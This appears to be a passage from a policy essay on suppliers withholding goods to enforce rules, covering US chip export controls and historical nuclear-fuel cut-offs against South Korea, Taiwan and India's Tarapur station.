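It is unclear whether Nvidia held back more than the law required. After 19 November it needed a licence for most shipments to the four countries, so withholding servers from a Singaporean company without one was ordinary compliance, even if all that company's customers were innocent. Two kinds of order could still go ahead without a licence: those for recipients with American headquarters or parents, if the supplier filed the monthly reports, and those already on their way when BIS published the rule, if they arrived within 30 days. The Financial Times described a halt across all four countries and mentioned no exceptions. If Nvidia stopped these orders too, it was over-complying.

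A supplier may refuse honest customers because the profit from each can be far smaller than the penalty for supplying a smuggler. Suppose, in another invented example, that a minor customer brings in $10 million of profit and the penalty is $2 billion. The supplier does better to refuse the customer if it thinks the chance of a penalty is above 0.5 percent. If 2 percent of such customers are smugglers and the authorities always catch them, the expected penalty is $40 million per customer, so the supplier refuses them all, including the 98 percent who are honest. At the same level of suspicion, it would still supply a customer who brings in $500 million of profit. Over-compliance therefore falls mostly on small and little-known buyers, who are also the least able to pay for an audit that would clear them.

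Unclear rules make the problem worse. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for the new licence while "the 90-day clock is ticking". BIS had also reversed its own advice on renting out computing power, so suppliers can't be sure that its current reassurances will last. A regulator can reduce over-compliance with little effort by publishing the application procedure along with the rule and protecting suppliers that followed its written advice.

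Caution can also spread to lenders. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. After the rule appeared, some of Aolani's bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, according to CNA. The lease may well have needed a licence, but BIS reviews applications case by case and might have approved it. The bankers could therefore end the project without any official deciding whether it endangered security. This would have the same effect on Aolani as a refused licence, but Aolani would have no official decision to appeal.

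### When a rival will fill the order

The calculation also depends on other suppliers. If a rival fills the order, the supplier that refused loses its profit without hurting the buyer. For instance, after Anthropic kept its limits on military use in 2026, the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's rivals. The risk of losing the sale to a rival remains even when every supplier would prefer the breach not to happen.

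Suppose two suppliers, A and B, could each fill an order worth $500 million in profit. If either sells, a scandal costs each of them $400 million, perhaps because lawmakers tighten the rules for the whole industry. If both sell, they split the order equally. The table shows each supplier's result in millions of dollars. These figures are also invented.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −400, B: +100 |
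| A sells | A: +100, B: −400 | A: −150, B: −150 |

A does better by selling, whether or not B sells. Selling earns A 100 instead of nothing if B refuses, and limits its loss to 150 instead of 400 if B sells. The same is true of B, so both sell and lose money, although both would have been better off if neither had sold. Competition law often makes it risky for them to agree to refuse.

A legal duty that binds both suppliers changes the result. With an expected penalty of $300 million for each supplier that sells, A would lose $200 million by selling if B refused and $450 million if B also sold. Refusing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. But if the law binds only A, B takes the whole order, so A loses $400 million and the buyer still gets its supplies.

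The November rule also binds rival suppliers, because it covers advanced chips from any American maker. BIS kept an older rule that extends its control to many foreign-made chips produced with American technology. A Chinese developer that loses its data centre in Malaysia can't simply rent an equally large one in another country, because the restriction on use applies worldwide. It could still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would be enough to run finished models but not to train a leading one.

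Chinese chip makers remain outside the rule. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the United States should keep selling to Chinese companies so that they stay dependent on American technology. His argument has some force over several years, since each refusal to sell gives Chinese developers another reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. It is weaker in the short run, while those developers still need Nvidia's chips for their largest training runs. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in the argument, because selling more chips raises its revenue whether or not anyone uses the dependence to enforce a rule.

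### The Remote Access Security Act

The common duty may also rest on uncertain law. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS explicit power to restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through the cloud. BIS had called for the bill but issued its rule without that explicit power. The bill has some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale published its analysis. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

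WilmerHale is therefore uncertain whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. This uncertainty affects some suppliers more than others. Requiring licences for physical shipments is a familiar use of export law, so Nvidia would have a poor defence if it sent servers to Malaysia without a licence. A Malaysian operator that rents out chips it already has could argue more plausibly that it is selling a service, not exporting anything. If the operator expected to win in court, its *q* would fall and it might keep its Chinese customers, although winning would not oblige Nvidia to sell it more chips.

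### Refusals without a legal order

Past American controls offer some evidence that suppliers act only under legal threat. In 2023, the United States put Inspur Group, a large Chinese cloud and server company, on the Entity List but did not list its subsidiaries. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export restrictions list* reports that suppliers were unsure whether they had to stop serving the subsidiaries too. Intel and IBM resumed business with them not long afterwards, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. The United States added six of the subsidiaries to the list in March 2025.

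The server maker Sugon is a similar case. After the United States restricted it in 2019, former Sugon executives started Nettrix, which used Sugon's technology and kept its links with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. TechRepublic, citing The New York Times, says the business in effect continued under a new name. This shows that the American companies continued to serve businesses closely tied to a restricted company when the restrictions did not prevent it, though it does not show that they broke the law.

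In two cases already described, however, suppliers refused service without facing an obvious penalty from a regulator for continuing. AWS suspended Parler without any government order, and Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli intelligence unit after press reports about its surveillance. Each company had something else to gain by stopping, such as better relations with its staff or relief from public criticism, which the formula counts under *G*. Both refusals also cost little for companies of their size. Parler was a small customer for AWS, and Microsoft kept the rest of its business with Israel.

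The view is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it predicts suppliers' behavior well when a lot of money is at stake. Public criticism can be enough to make a supplier give up a small account or one service. For several years, it did not make Nvidia give up a region where it may earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and there is no reason to expect it to. A buyer can judge the threat by estimating its own share of the supplier's profit and checking whether a regulator is watching the supplier. If its share is large and no regulator is watching, the buyer can reasonably expect deliveries to continue even after the supplier learns of the breach.

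## Threatening a cut-off before the breach is complete

In the earlier example, stopping supply would have cost the supplier $550 million in lost profit and damages. The supplier avoids this loss if it only threatens a cut-off and the buyer gives way. If a threat had a one-in-five chance of failing, and the supplier always carried out the threats that failed, each threat would cost it $110 million on average. But once a threat has failed, carrying it out would cost the full $550 million, so the supplier may back down. A buyer that foresees this will ignore the threat.

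A threat can also give a buyer more reason to comply than a cut-off that has already begun, because the buyer can still avoid the whole loss. The invented buyer with 200 days of stock would lose $2 million a day for the 180 days between running out and getting a substitute. Complying before the shortage starts would save it $360 million. After 130 days of shortage, the substitute is only 50 days away, and complying would save $100 million, which is what compliance costs. From then on, the buyer does better to hold out.

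The buyer also loses less by giving in early. For example, a government can cancel an order for a forbidden plant more cheaply than it can dismantle a finished one. These advantages depend on the buyer believing the threat. ZTE ignored a standing threat and gave in only after its supplies had stopped. In the 1970s, two governments that relied on American protection gave in while they still had their supplies, after first resisting.

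### South Korea, 1975–1976

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. The United States had decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops in the country, and Park doubted that it would defend him. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) presents declassified American documents on the dispute that followed. According to a late 1974 report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Park had told scientists to build bombs by 1977. American intelligence thought he would need longer.

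South Korea was buying a small reprocessing plant from France, which would let it extract plutonium for bombs from used reactor fuel. Korean officials called it a training facility. American officials replied that a year of uninterrupted operation could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

South Korea's first power reactor did not start until 1977, so a fuel embargo in 1975 would not have closed any power stations. The country depended on foreigners for reactors and for the money to buy them. It wanted a loan from the American Export-Import Bank for Kori II, its second American power reactor, and was negotiating with Canada for CANDU power reactors and a research reactor.

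Canada was the first to win a concession by threatening to withhold supply. India had embarrassed Ottawa by using a Canadian-supplied reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. Canada now refused to sell reactors to South Korea unless it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Park agreed on 7 March 1975, according to Carnegie Endowment (2017). Korean officials still hoped to buy the research reactor as well, although Canadian records show that Ottawa thought that sale unlikely. South Korea completed ratification in April but continued its talks with France.

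A Korean official had said that the French plant would process used fuel from American-supplied reactors. The United States first responded by claiming a legal right to veto this under its cooperation agreement with South Korea, and Seoul accepted that reading in the summer of 1975. Canada was demanding a similar veto over fuel from Canadian-supplied reactors. With both vetoes in place, South Korea would have had little fuel it could lawfully process at the plant.

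Washington then threatened the supply of new reactors. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* describes a plan to warn Seoul that reprocessing could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, particularly the Kori II loan. Ambassador Richard Sneider delivered the warning on 8 September to the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, who rejected it. Lho argued that cancelling would ruin South Korea's credibility with France, and that Japan was buying the same technology. Sneider received another refusal later that autumn.

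In November, Habib and Lord (1975) informed Kissinger in *Korean Reprocessing* that Seoul had told France it would go ahead. The two officials suspected that Seoul was partly bluffing and recommended more pressure. Their fallback was a moratorium on the plant, which would let Park retreat without humiliation. On 2 December, Kissinger chose more pressure.

That month Seoul asked what American nuclear aid it would receive if it cancelled the French contract, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Washington offered to send people to discuss cooperation, but only after South Korea had decided to cancel. Canada again refused to sell its reactors, this time unless South Korea gave an assurance that it would not build the plant. Canada and South Korea signed an agreement in January 1976.

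South Korea gave up the French plant but kept its power reactor programme and pursued nuclear research in cooperation with the United States. Park's government did not formally suspend the weapons programme until December 1976, most of a year after giving up the plant, and American officials later had new reasons to worry about Korean nuclear work.

France could have weakened the threat by selling South Korea power reactors as well as the reprocessing plant. Kissinger's advisers feared that South Korea might buy them, which would have made the American loan and the Canadian sale less important. But a French official had told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales, and that France would accept cancellation if someone reimbursed the manufacturer, Saint-Gobain. The United States and Canada could therefore threaten South Korea without France taking their place.

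### Taiwan's promises, 1976–1978

Taiwan already had a reactor suited to making plutonium. Canada had supplied it to Taiwan's Institute for Nuclear Energy Research, and it was the same model that India used to make plutonium for its nuclear test. American intelligence estimated in 1972 that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The institute was also building a "hot laboratory", where staff could separate small amounts of plutonium.

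A fuel embargo would probably have taken a long time to stop this reactor. It ran on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment, and Taiwan bought about 100 tonnes of uranium from South Africa between 1972 and 1974 (Taipei Times, 1999). Taiwan's power programme was much more exposed. In the spring of 1977 its first power reactor was still awaiting a licence, and a senior Taiwanese official travelled to Washington to discuss it.

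*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) traces a series of American warnings and Taiwanese promises. In 1973 a visiting American team told the foreign minister that suspicious work would put nuclear cooperation at risk, and he replied that Taiwan had dropped its plans for a reprocessing plant. In 1976 Washington learned that Taiwan was negotiating for reprocessing equipment again. It protested that September, and Taiwan promised to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". By January 1977 the institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about the same technology. An inspector then found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover, though nobody found any fuel missing.

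The Carter administration responded in March 1977 by asking for much more than a promise:

- Taiwan was to place all its present and future nuclear facilities under its cooperation agreement with the United States.
- It was to end work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water, which reactors of the Canadian type need in order to run.
- It was to suspend the research reactor and send its plutonium to the United States.

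Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave way in April. Taiwan ended its reprocessing deal, closed the hot laboratory and shut down the reactor, telling most of the staff that the reactor needed routine maintenance.

Taiwan kept the reactor, however. *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (State Department, 1977) made a restart depend on agreement about used fuel, safeguards and the research programme, and the reactor was running again in 1978. That year, American inspectors suspected a military institute of secretly working on enrichment. Chiang, by then president, complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", and gave another written assurance.

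The reactor went on producing plutonium for another decade. In 1982 the two sides agreed to remove its used fuel, but Negroponte (1986), in *Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR) Spent Fuel*, reported that about 2,000 used rods were still in storage and that the reactor was adding 180 a year. Washington had also wanted since 1977 to convert the reactor to a fuel that posed less risk. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) lists a December 1987 paper on assistance with that conversion. The pressure of 1977 had closed a laboratory within weeks, but after it eased, ten years of talks did not settle what to do about the reactor.

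### The reactor closes, 1988

In the late 1980s Taiwan again tried to secretly build the capability to separate plutonium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, was working for the CIA, which took him and his family to the United States in January 1988, KVIA reports. President Chiang died that month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the work.

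American officials visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium in it. The United States insisted that Taiwan dismantle the cell, shut down the research reactor and sign another pledge to give up weapons research. Taiwan kept its power stations, but by March officials were discussing how to decommission the research reactor, and in May and June they were arranging to ship its heavy water to the United States.

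These last measures were harder to reverse than the earlier promises. Taiwan could resume talks with a Dutch firm whenever it thought it could avoid detection, but to restart a reactor that had lost its heavy water, it would have to find more. A supplier with a strong threat should therefore ask for physical changes, because the threat may be weaker by the time the buyer breaks a promise. The United States was able to threaten Taiwan in time only because it had an informant inside the institute.

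### The fuel threat and the alliance

Both governments relied on the United States for protection as well as nuclear supplies, which makes the cases harder to interpret. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* says that Washington threatened to break off its alliance with South Korea if the nuclear work continued. If that threat persuaded Park, the case is weak evidence about the effect of withholding supplies.

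The South Korean documents provide a partial answer. In September 1975 Sneider warned that the reactor loan and future nuclear support were at risk, and South Korea refused. It softened only after Kissinger had ordered stronger pressure. When Burr published the documents in 2017, the records of some key talks that winter were still secret, as was part of Park's August 1975 conversation about nuclear matters with the American defence secretary. The released papers don't show how much of the final concession was due to the reactors and how much to the alliance.

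Canada's ultimatum of March 1975 is better evidence, because Canada did not guarantee South Korea's defence. Canadian diplomats told the American embassy that Park had decided to ratify the treaty "largely because of Canadian pressure in connection with the CANDU reactor sale". They had some reason to exaggerate their influence, and Sneider was also pressing for ratification. Still, the threat to withhold reactors probably secured the treaty commitment largely by itself, although stopping the reprocessing plant took pressure from both Canada and the United States.

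Canada's later threat was less independent of American policy. According to The Korea Times (2008), Washington told Seoul it could have the Canadian reactor if it abandoned the French plant.

The threats against Taiwan are harder to separate. The Americans explicitly mentioned nuclear cooperation in 1973, and a 1978 law allowed the president to suspend nuclear exports to a government that violated safeguards or its cooperation agreement. But the record of the April 1977 meeting at which Chiang made his largest concessions was still unavailable thirty years later. Burr attributes American influence to the United States' role as Taiwan's "strategic protector". The defence treaty had lapsed by 1988, when Taiwan gave up the reactor, so a formal alliance was not essential. But Taiwan still bought American weapons, and by then it had six power reactors to keep supplied.

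Threatening to end an alliance gives a government a new reason to want a bomb, which threatening to cut off its reactor fuel does not. Lodal and Elliott made a related point in 1975, when they wrote that South Korea's basic incentives to develop weapons would remain even if Washington stopped the French deal. Threatening the alliance raises what the buyer expects to lose from a breach, but also what it gives up by complying. A company that sells chips or computing capacity avoids this problem, but it has no alliance to threaten when withholding supplies is not enough.

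### Miller's study

The threats against South Korea and Taiwan are known because archives released the papers. Other threats may have worked without leaving a public record, and some governments may have given up on nuclear weapons before anyone had to threaten them. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that overlooking such cases has made sanctions look much less effective than they are.

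His argument starts from the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions against nuclear proliferators credible. Leaders could now predict the sanctions a weapons programme would bring. Those who depended heavily on the United States, economically or for their security, had the most to lose and did not start one. Leaders with little to lose went ahead anyway and did not stop when sanctions were imposed. The American record of imposed sanctions is poor because the threat had already deterred the governments that sanctions could have hurt.

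The record can be misleading. Suppose six governments start weapons programmes, their supplier cuts off all six, and one gives up. This could have happened in two ways.

| | The threat deters | The threat does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that would start if nobody threatened them | 20 | 6 |
| Deterred before starting | 14 | 0 |
| Start and lose their supplies | 6 | 6 |
| Give up after the cut-off | 1 | 1 |
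| Success rate of the cut-offs | 17% | 17% |
| Share of all intended programmes stopped | 75% | 17% |

Someone who studied only the cut-offs would find the same 17 percent in both columns. This is a selection problem, because the cut-offs that happen, such as the American halt to fuel supplies for Tarapur, come disproportionately from disputes in which the threat had already failed.

A study of whether threatened cut-offs deter nuclear programmes has to include the governments that never started one. Miller used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that countries dependent on the United States were less likely to start a programme once the threat was credible, but that sanctions after the late 1970s did not halt programmes already under way. According to Brown University's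 profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards.

Miller argues in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that a credible threat of sanctions can stop an existing nuclear programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions when it began. This fits South Korea and Taiwan, which may otherwise seem to contradict him because both had already started programmes. They did so before the new laws, when a government could reasonably expect Washington to overlook a programme.

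### Threatened and imposed sanctions

Research on sanctions in general reaches a similar conclusion. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that many disputes end at the threat stage, and that threats at that stage win larger concessions than imposed sanctions do. This doesn't prove that a given supplier would do better to threaten than to cut off supply, because buyers that give way to a threat may be more dependent, or face easier demands, than those that hold out.

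Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz asked in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (2005) why a target that had resisted a threat would give way to the sanction itself. They concluded that the target must have made a mistake that the sanction corrects. It may have underestimated the damage or the sender's determination, or believed that the sender would punish it whatever it did. ZTE, which gave way once BIS had acted on the company's false letters, fits this account well. A buyer that has correctly judged the damage and the supplier's intentions has no such reason to change course after a cut-off.

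### Objections to the deterrence argument

The main difficulty with Miller's evidence is that American protection can reduce a country's need for its own bomb, whether or not it fears sanctions. Miller counts security dependence as part of a country's vulnerability, so a low rate of new programmes among American allies could reflect reassurance as well as fear. South Korea is a useful check because Park started his programme when he lost confidence in American protection, and gave up the plant under pressure while he still had those doubts. But one case can't show how common this was.

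Other controls also grew stronger in the same years. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, published a roundtable on Miller's later book in which critics objected that he had neglected the Soviet Union's role and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If suppliers refuse to sell reprocessing plants to anyone, fewer governments will start programmes, even without fear of a cut-off. The objection is serious because the group took shape in 1975, shortly before the American laws that Miller emphasises. Another reviewer in the roundtable, Julia MacDonald, found his evidence on sanctions convincing.

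In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller later found that countries with civilian nuclear power were not significantly more likely to pursue a bomb, even though they have more of the skills needed to build one. He argues that this is partly because they have more to lose from sanctions, since their power stations need foreign fuel and equipment. This supports the idea that dependence on foreign supplies can deter proliferation independently of an alliance. But governments that never wanted weapons may find it easier to buy reactors, which would produce a similar pattern.

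The ISSF critics also asked whether American policy would survive polarised party politics, citing President Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran that his predecessor had negotiated. A buyer has less reason to comply if it expects to lose supply anyway. South Korea asked in December 1975 what it would get for cancelling the French contract. A government that asks this today also has to consider whether the next president will honour the offer.

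## Carrying out a cut-off against a state: nuclear fuel for Tarapur

South Korea and Taiwan gave way before they lost their nuclear supplies. India did not, and the United States eventually stopped supplying fuel for the Indian power station at Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay (now Mumbai). The dispute began with India's first nuclear test in 1974 and outlasted American supply by more than a decade. The record is unusually full because officials on both sides had to explain their actions to their legislatures.

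### The bargain of 1963

The text of the supply agreement is in the United Nations' *Recueil des Traités* (1964), a volume of its treaty series. The United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium that Tarapur's two reactors needed for 30 years, starting in October 1963. In return, India promised to run the reactors only on American fuel and on material produced from it, such as plutonium. It also accepted restrictions on that fuel:

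- India would not use it for atomic weapons or any other military purpose.
- Inspectors could check where it was. The IAEA took over this task in 1971.
- India could reprocess the used fuel at home only after both governments had determined that safeguards would work there.
- India could not pass it to another country without American approval.

India had promised to use only American fuel at Tarapur, so it was legally bound to depend on the United States. Even if another state offered uranium, India could not use it there unless the agreement was changed.

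The United States also had a right to withhold supplies. If India broke the safeguards or its guarantees and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the United States could suspend or end the agreement and demand its material back. But this right covered only what India did with American supplies for Tarapur, not India's other reactors, which would become the subject of the dispute.

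India also inserted a sentence saying that it accepted safeguards on the reactors only because they would run on American fuel. The United States expressly dissociated itself from that sentence. If the fuel stopped, India could therefore argue that it no longer had a reason to admit inspectors.

### The 1974 test and the 1978 act

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. Tarapur played no part in the test. In 1970 the United States had told India that it must not use American material in nuclear explosives, but India maintained that its device was peaceful. The United States then obtained an explicit promise that India would use Tarapur's fuel only to run the power station.

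American deliveries continued, but they began to arrive late. The Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States to Put off Release of Enriched Uranium* (1978) records a debate in the lower house of India's parliament that March. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told members that Tarapur needed 17 to 21 tonnes of enriched uranium a year. A shipment of 7.6 tonnes due the previous September had not come, and the station was already producing less electricity. Desai still expected the Americans to deliver. If they said they could not, he said, "all other avenues are open to us", including reprocessing. He also said he would rather close Tarapur than sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for fuel.

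Thirteen days before the debate, President Jimmy Carter had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. It made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to any country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state. India admitted inspectors to plants that used foreign material but not to several it had built itself. India said it would open those when every other country, including the nuclear powers, did the same.

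The act gave buyers up to two years to comply. The new condition applied to export applications filed after 10 September 1979, and to earlier ones if the first shipment "would occur" after 10 March 1980. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, issued the licences. If it could not approve one, the president could authorise the export, and Congress could block it only if both houses voted to do so.

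Carter used this power for the delayed 7.6 tonnes in April 1978. The House of Representatives let his decision stand by 227 votes to 181.

### Thirty-eight tons

India applied for two more shipments, in September 1978 and August 1979, totaling about 38 tons, or roughly two years' supply. Both applications met the filing deadline, but the fuel was still in the United States on 10 March 1980.

The State Department argued that the new condition did not apply, because India had planned to receive the fuel in time and only American delays had prevented it. The Commission's general counsel disagreed in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act* (Bickwit 1980), pointing out that an application for South Africa had been pending since 1975. On the State Department's reading, the government could approve that application in 1985 without full-scope safeguards, which Congress can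 hardly have wanted. In May 1980 all five commissioners concluded that they could not issue the licences for India, and they left Carter to decide whether to send the fuel anyway.

He authorised it on 19 June. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher explained why in U.S. Senate hearings published as *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). He expected India to consider itself free of its obligations if the United States refused. India might then reprocess the used fuel and withdraw Tarapur from inspection. No country had ever withdrawn a plant from IAEA safeguards. The Soviet Union had already offered to supply the uranium. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier, and the administration wanted better relations with India. Sending the fuel would preserve India's obligations for another year or two and leave time for talks.

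Senator John Glenn, who had helped write the 1978 act, thought that an exception for India would make it extremely hard to refuse anyone else. Henry Rowen of Stanford University objected to the bargain itself. Tarapur's used fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, which he called a kind of hostage. At the rate American officials had applied to South Korea, three bombs from 20 kilograms, that was enough for 150 bombs, though plutonium from power reactors is harder to use in weapons. India was in effect demanding more fuel in return for leaving the plutonium alone. Rowen argued that India's obligations would end in 1993 anyway, and that every new shipment would add to the plutonium it could then claim.

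In September 1980 the House voted against the shipments by 298 to 98. The Senate upheld them by 48 to 46, so two senators changing sides would have stopped the fuel. Two years earlier the House had comfortably approved a smaller shipment. India could now see that even a president who wanted to supply the fuel might soon be unable to.

### How American supply ended

Christopher had promised the senators that the two shipments would set no precedent. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, described what followed in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). By April 1981 one shipment had arrived and India was still waiting for the other. American officials told India formally that it needed no further assurance of supply because it already had the agreement, but informally that more fuel would not be easy to get.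 At talks in Washington that month, they suggested an "amicable termination".

The cut-off came through late shipments and unanswered applications, with no single decision to end supply, so India had years of warning. Rao told parliament that Tarapur would keep running whatever happened. When a member asked about going to the International Court of Justice, he replied that India had no interest in courts or complaints and only wanted to know whether the agreement would survive.

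In July 1982, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi and President Ronald Reagan agreed that France would provide the fuel. The United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America* lists an exchange of notes on 30 November 1982 that amended the 1963 agreement. French deliveries began in 1983.

Parliamentary records rule out the much earlier date that some accounts give for the change. *France stops supply of uranium* (1993), in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, says France had supplied Tarapur since 1977. But in March 1978 Desai said India imported enriched uranium only from the United States, and in 1981 Rao was still waiting for an American shipment. India also needed the November 1982 amendment before it could use French fuel without breaking its promise of exclusivity. The mistake may come from the American delivery that India should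 have received in September 1977.

France stopped supplying fuel in October 1993, when the 30-year term ended. It had adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of its exports, as had the rest of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1992. According to Down To Earth, France indicated that it might continue if India signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India refused again and found other sellers.

| Supplier | Deliveries | Safeguards required |
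|---|---|---|
| United States | Until about 1981 | Tarapur and its fuel; full-scope under the 1978 act |
| France | 1983–1993 | Tarapur and its fuel |
| China | From 1995 | Tarapur and its fuel |
| Russia | From 2001 | Tarapur and its fuel |

China did not yet belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Russia was a member but relied on a safety exception that most other members thought did not apply. Nearly all suppliers followed the rule, but that was not enough to cut off Tarapur's fuel. The plant used only about 20 tonnes a year, so one willing seller could keep it running without using much of its own stock.

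### Whether India was still bound

India objected on legal grounds that the United States had changed the terms of the 1963 agreement while it was still in force. Rao called the agreement a treaty, which an American statute could not alter retroactively. The general rules of treaty law support him, since a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach. The American right to withhold fuel did not help the United States either, because it applied only if India had broken its promises about Tarapur. Christopher told the Senate that, as far as the administration knew, India had kept them.

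The best American answer was in the sales contract that put the agreement into effect. Two commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, had relied on it in March 1979, in separate views attached to Bickwit's memorandum. The 1966 contract required India to comply with American law and any changes to American law or policy on the supply of nuclear material. A 1971 amendment required the purchaser to obtain all necessary licences. On this reading, India had agreed in advance that Congress might add conditions, and could not complain if it ignored them and its fuel did not arrive.

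This argument has some force. But if any new American law could suspend deliveries, the promise of fuel for 30 years meant little, even though India had given up every other supplier in return for it. A tribunal might have read the clause more narrowly, as covering only export paperwork and ordinary regulation, but none ever considered it.

Even if the United States had broken its promise, as India claimed, India would not necessarily have been free to do as it liked with the fuel it already had. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, ending a treaty normally frees both sides from future duties but preserves rights created while the treaty was being carried out. India had received more than 200 tons of fuel on condition that it use the fuel peacefully and admit inspectors, and it would have been odd for a dispute over the next 19 tons to cancel those conditions.

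The agreement was less clear about reprocessing. India needed a "joint determination" to reprocess fuel, which suggests an American veto, but the two governments had to determine only whether they could apply safeguards effectively. India argued that a properly inspected plant met that test. The United States also worried that other countries would follow India's example, but the agreement did not list this as a reason to refuse. M. R. Srinivasan, who had helped to negotiate the agreement, still insisted in 1993 that the Americans had specifically allowed reprocessing.

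The two sides also disagreed about what would happen after 1993, when the 30-year agreement was due to expire. Its text did not state that the restrictions on the fuel would continue. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), a legal brief from an American group that campaigns against proliferation, argued that the United States would keep its right to prevent reprocessing, and that India was already in breach because it had announced that it would ignore this right in 1993. India could answer that the drafters had deliberately set a time limit. The brief recommended using the French deliveries as leverage, because France was only supplying fuel on America's behalf. The United States could suspend them until India gave assurances and, if that failed, demand early repayment of its aid loans to India. The brief recognised that the American position would be weaker after the last delivery.

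### A cut-off can release the buyer

A supplier often has other promises from the buyer besides the one it wants to enforce. The United States wanted inspections at India's unsafeguarded plants. It already had inspections at Tarapur, a say over more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and the right to stop India from passing the fuel on. Stopping supply put all of these at risk. The supplier's calculation therefore needs another term. With *R* as the value of the promises that the buyer will stop keeping, the supplier gains from a cut-off only if

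*q* × *F* + *G* > *L* + *C* + *R*.

At Tarapur, the lost sales mattered little to the United States, and *R* was the main argument for continuing supply. A supplier may find it harder to punish a buyer that has promised more in return for supply.

A drafter can lower *R* by making duties continue after supply ends, as commercial contracts commonly do for confidentiality. Congress learned this from Tarapur, and the 1978 act requires new cooperation agreements to keep safeguards on American material for as long as the buyer has it, even if the agreement ends or either side suspends it. The buyer then has no legal ground to expel inspectors when deliveries stop.

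The clause still has to be enforced, and a supplier that has stopped deliveries has none left to withhold if the buyer also breaks the surviving duties. It helps if someone else checks the buyer's compliance and other suppliers care about the result. Cloud providers face a milder form of this difficulty. When a provider closes an account, it can no longer see what the customer does, and the customer may move to a provider that monitors less closely.

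### What the cut-off achieved

India never accepted full-scope safeguards, the condition that the United States was trying to enforce. Desai had already said that he would close Tarapur before accepting them, and his successors did not have to choose between the two. In 2008, the United States itself pushed for the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from this requirement.

The late deliveries reduced Tarapur's output. The State Department reported that by September 1978 the station was running below capacity to save fuel, in a region where demand for electricity exceeded even its full output. By August 1979 its stock of fresh fuel was almost exhausted. India endured these shortages without changing its policy, and French fuel arrived before the station had to close. The reactors later ran below their original rating mainly because of technical faults, so their output is a poor measure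 of the cut-off's effect after 1983.

Inspections continued, contrary to Christopher's fears. The IAEA had based its safeguards at Tarapur on the 1963 agreement, and India could have tried to end them when that agreement expired, but it signed a new safeguards agreement in 1994. As far as is publicly known, India also left the American fuel in storage, even though the Clinton administration had nothing left to restrain it except American officials' 1993 warning that they would react "very sharply" to reprocessing.

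India probably kept admitting inspectors because it still needed foreign uranium. France, China and Russia all required safeguards at Tarapur, and India would have found it harder to buy from any of them if it had just expelled the IAEA. The replacement suppliers made it possible for India to refuse full-scope safeguards, but they also helped to preserve the narrower inspections. If the cut-off had been complete, India would have had less to lose by expelling the inspectors.

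The cut-off could do little to hinder India's weapons programme. India made its weapons plutonium in research reactors that ran on natural uranium, which it could produce itself, while Tarapur needed enriched uranium. The cut-off could therefore serve only as a penalty. By the time India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, it had spent more than twenty years learning to manage without American nuclear help.

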